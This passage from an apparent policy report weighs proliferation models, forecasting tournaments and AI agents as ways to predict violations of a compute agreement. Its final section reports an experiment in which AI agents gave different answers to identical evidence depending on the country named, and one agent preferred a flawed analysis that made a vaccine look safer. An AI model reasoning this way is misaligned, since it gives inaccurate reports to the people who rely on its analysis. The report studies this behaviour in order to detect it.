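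### Statistical models of proliferation

Statistical models based on a state's wealth, enemies and alliances are an alternative to these judgements, but so far they have explained past cases better than they have predicted new ones. Bell (2016), in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, found that most of the variables scholars had proposed did not strongly explain which states sought nuclear weapons, and even fewer improved predictions.

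The difference arises because a model can, by chance, fit the cases used to build it. Suppose researchers test 40 variables with no real effect at the usual 5% significance level. They should expect two to look significant, and if the tests are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. Researchers can guard against this with an out-of-sample test, in which they build the model on some cases and check its predictions on others. Only ten states have acquired nuclear weapons, so there are very few cases to divide between building the model and checking it.

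The data are also uncertain. Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, note that researchers often cannot say exactly when a nuclear programme began or ended, and seldom check whether different dates would change their results. Models also tend to leave out factors that are hard to measure, such as national prestige and the influence of bureaucracies. A model of compute violations would have the same problem with dates.

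*Predicting Proliferation* (Kaplow and Gartzke, 2016) set out to build a model to predict nuclear proliferation rather than explain it, using all known nuclear weapons programmes. Such data leave out any undiscovered programmes, and testing the model on more cases from the same records would not reveal the resulting error.

Kaplow trained models on one period and tested them on others, and found that the causes of proliferation had changed over time. A model of violations of compute limits would have to extrapolate much further, from nuclear weapons to chips as well as from one period to another. The existing models may still help a panel identify factors to consider, but they are not a reliable basis for turning those factors into a probability.

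### Forecasting tournaments

The largest body of scored geopolitical forecasts comes from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a tournament funded by the US government from 2010. More than 9,000 people answered about 600 questions, such as whether Serbia would become an official candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011. The project won the tournament. Martin reports that it was also more accurate than professional analysts with access to classified information, though one of his two sources for this is Good Judgment Inc., the project's commercial successor.

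Even if the comparison is fair, it probably does not extend to covert violations. Someone forecasting Serbia's candidacy could learn most of what mattered from newspapers and official statements. The decisive evidence about a secret data centre might be one intercepted message or one photograph from inside the building, and a crowd without access to it could not compensate by reasoning well.

The horizons were also short, from one day to 549 days, and the longest is about 15% of the reference case's ten years. Many forecasts were made much closer to the outcome, because participants could update their answers until a question closed, so a good average score partly reflects how easy some questions had become by the end. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also asked for forecasts to the end of the century, but the check of its 38 near-term questions provides little evidence about how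 accurate those will be.

Experts did less well in Tetlock's earlier research. In forecasts of one to five years, specialists struggled to do better than people from other fields, or than a simple projection of past rates for changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. Accuracy fell as events became more distant, at a rate that varied by region, period and subject. There is therefore no general formula for estimating a forecaster's accuracy at ten years from their accuracy at one.

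For a compute agreement, tournament results are most useful for forecasting public events that might precede a violation or a collapse. A forecaster with a good record could probably judge well whether China will refuse an inspection in the next six months or whether Congress will cut the inspectors' funding. Those forecasts resemble the tournament's questions in how far ahead they look, how often such events happen and how public the outcomes are, while a forecast that China will hide 80,000 H100e over ten years differs in all three respects.

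### Whether AI agents treat evidence consistently

If AI agents could take over some of the work of reading chip records and combining reports, a government would need to know whether they treated evidence about different countries alike. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, tested four agents by giving them identical data under different names. In the geopolitical task, the data were 843 invented records of historical parallels, expert assessments and military simulations about whether an attacker would win decisively in 2028. Some versions named China and Taiwan, some named Turkey and Cyprus, and others used only letters. Each agent completed the task 50 times under each label.

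Before seeing the data, the agents rated Turkey more likely than China to succeed. They then gave Turkey a higher probability on identical evidence. Yang had set the true probability at 58% and asked whether it was above 50%, so a modest shift in an agent's estimate could change its answer. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the four agents, was a partial exception because its yes-or-no answers in this task hardly varied with the country named.

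This behaviour can be reasonable. An analyst who knows something about Taiwan's defences should use that knowledge, and Bayes' rule requires a starting probability. But a reader may not realise that the agent has supplied one. Suppose an agent starts with unstated probabilities of 10% for an American violation and 30% for a Chinese one, then sees identical evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 in both cases. It would report 25% for the United States and 56% for China. A reader who thought these figures reflected only the evidence would wrongly conclude that the evidence against China was much stronger.

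Yang also found signs of motivated reasoning, in which an agent looks for or selects evidence that favours what it already believes. The signs were clearest in a medical task and weaker in the geopolitical one. The medical data showed that an exposure caused cancer. After running the correct analysis, Claude Opus 4.8 issued an average of 4.5 more commands when the exposure was a COVID-19 vaccine and 1.1 when it was alcohol. It often then preferred a flawed analysis that made the vaccine look safer.

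Clearer instructions reduced the problem but did not remove it. With the original wording, another agent, GLM-5.2, found harm in 100% of the alcohol runs and 12% of the vaccine runs. When Yang specified what to estimate and which measurements came after the exposure, it found harm in 46% of the vaccine runs. An inspection agency could similarly write its rules for interpreting missing chips before an agent saw any records.

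The experiment measured consistency rather than accuracy. An agent that gave the same answer under every name could be wrong, and one that used the names might forecast real events better. Yang's method would be easy to copy for a compute agreement. Analysts could run each case with the real names, with the names swapped and with no names. If the answer changed, they would have reason to ask the agent for its starting probability before relying on its conclusion.
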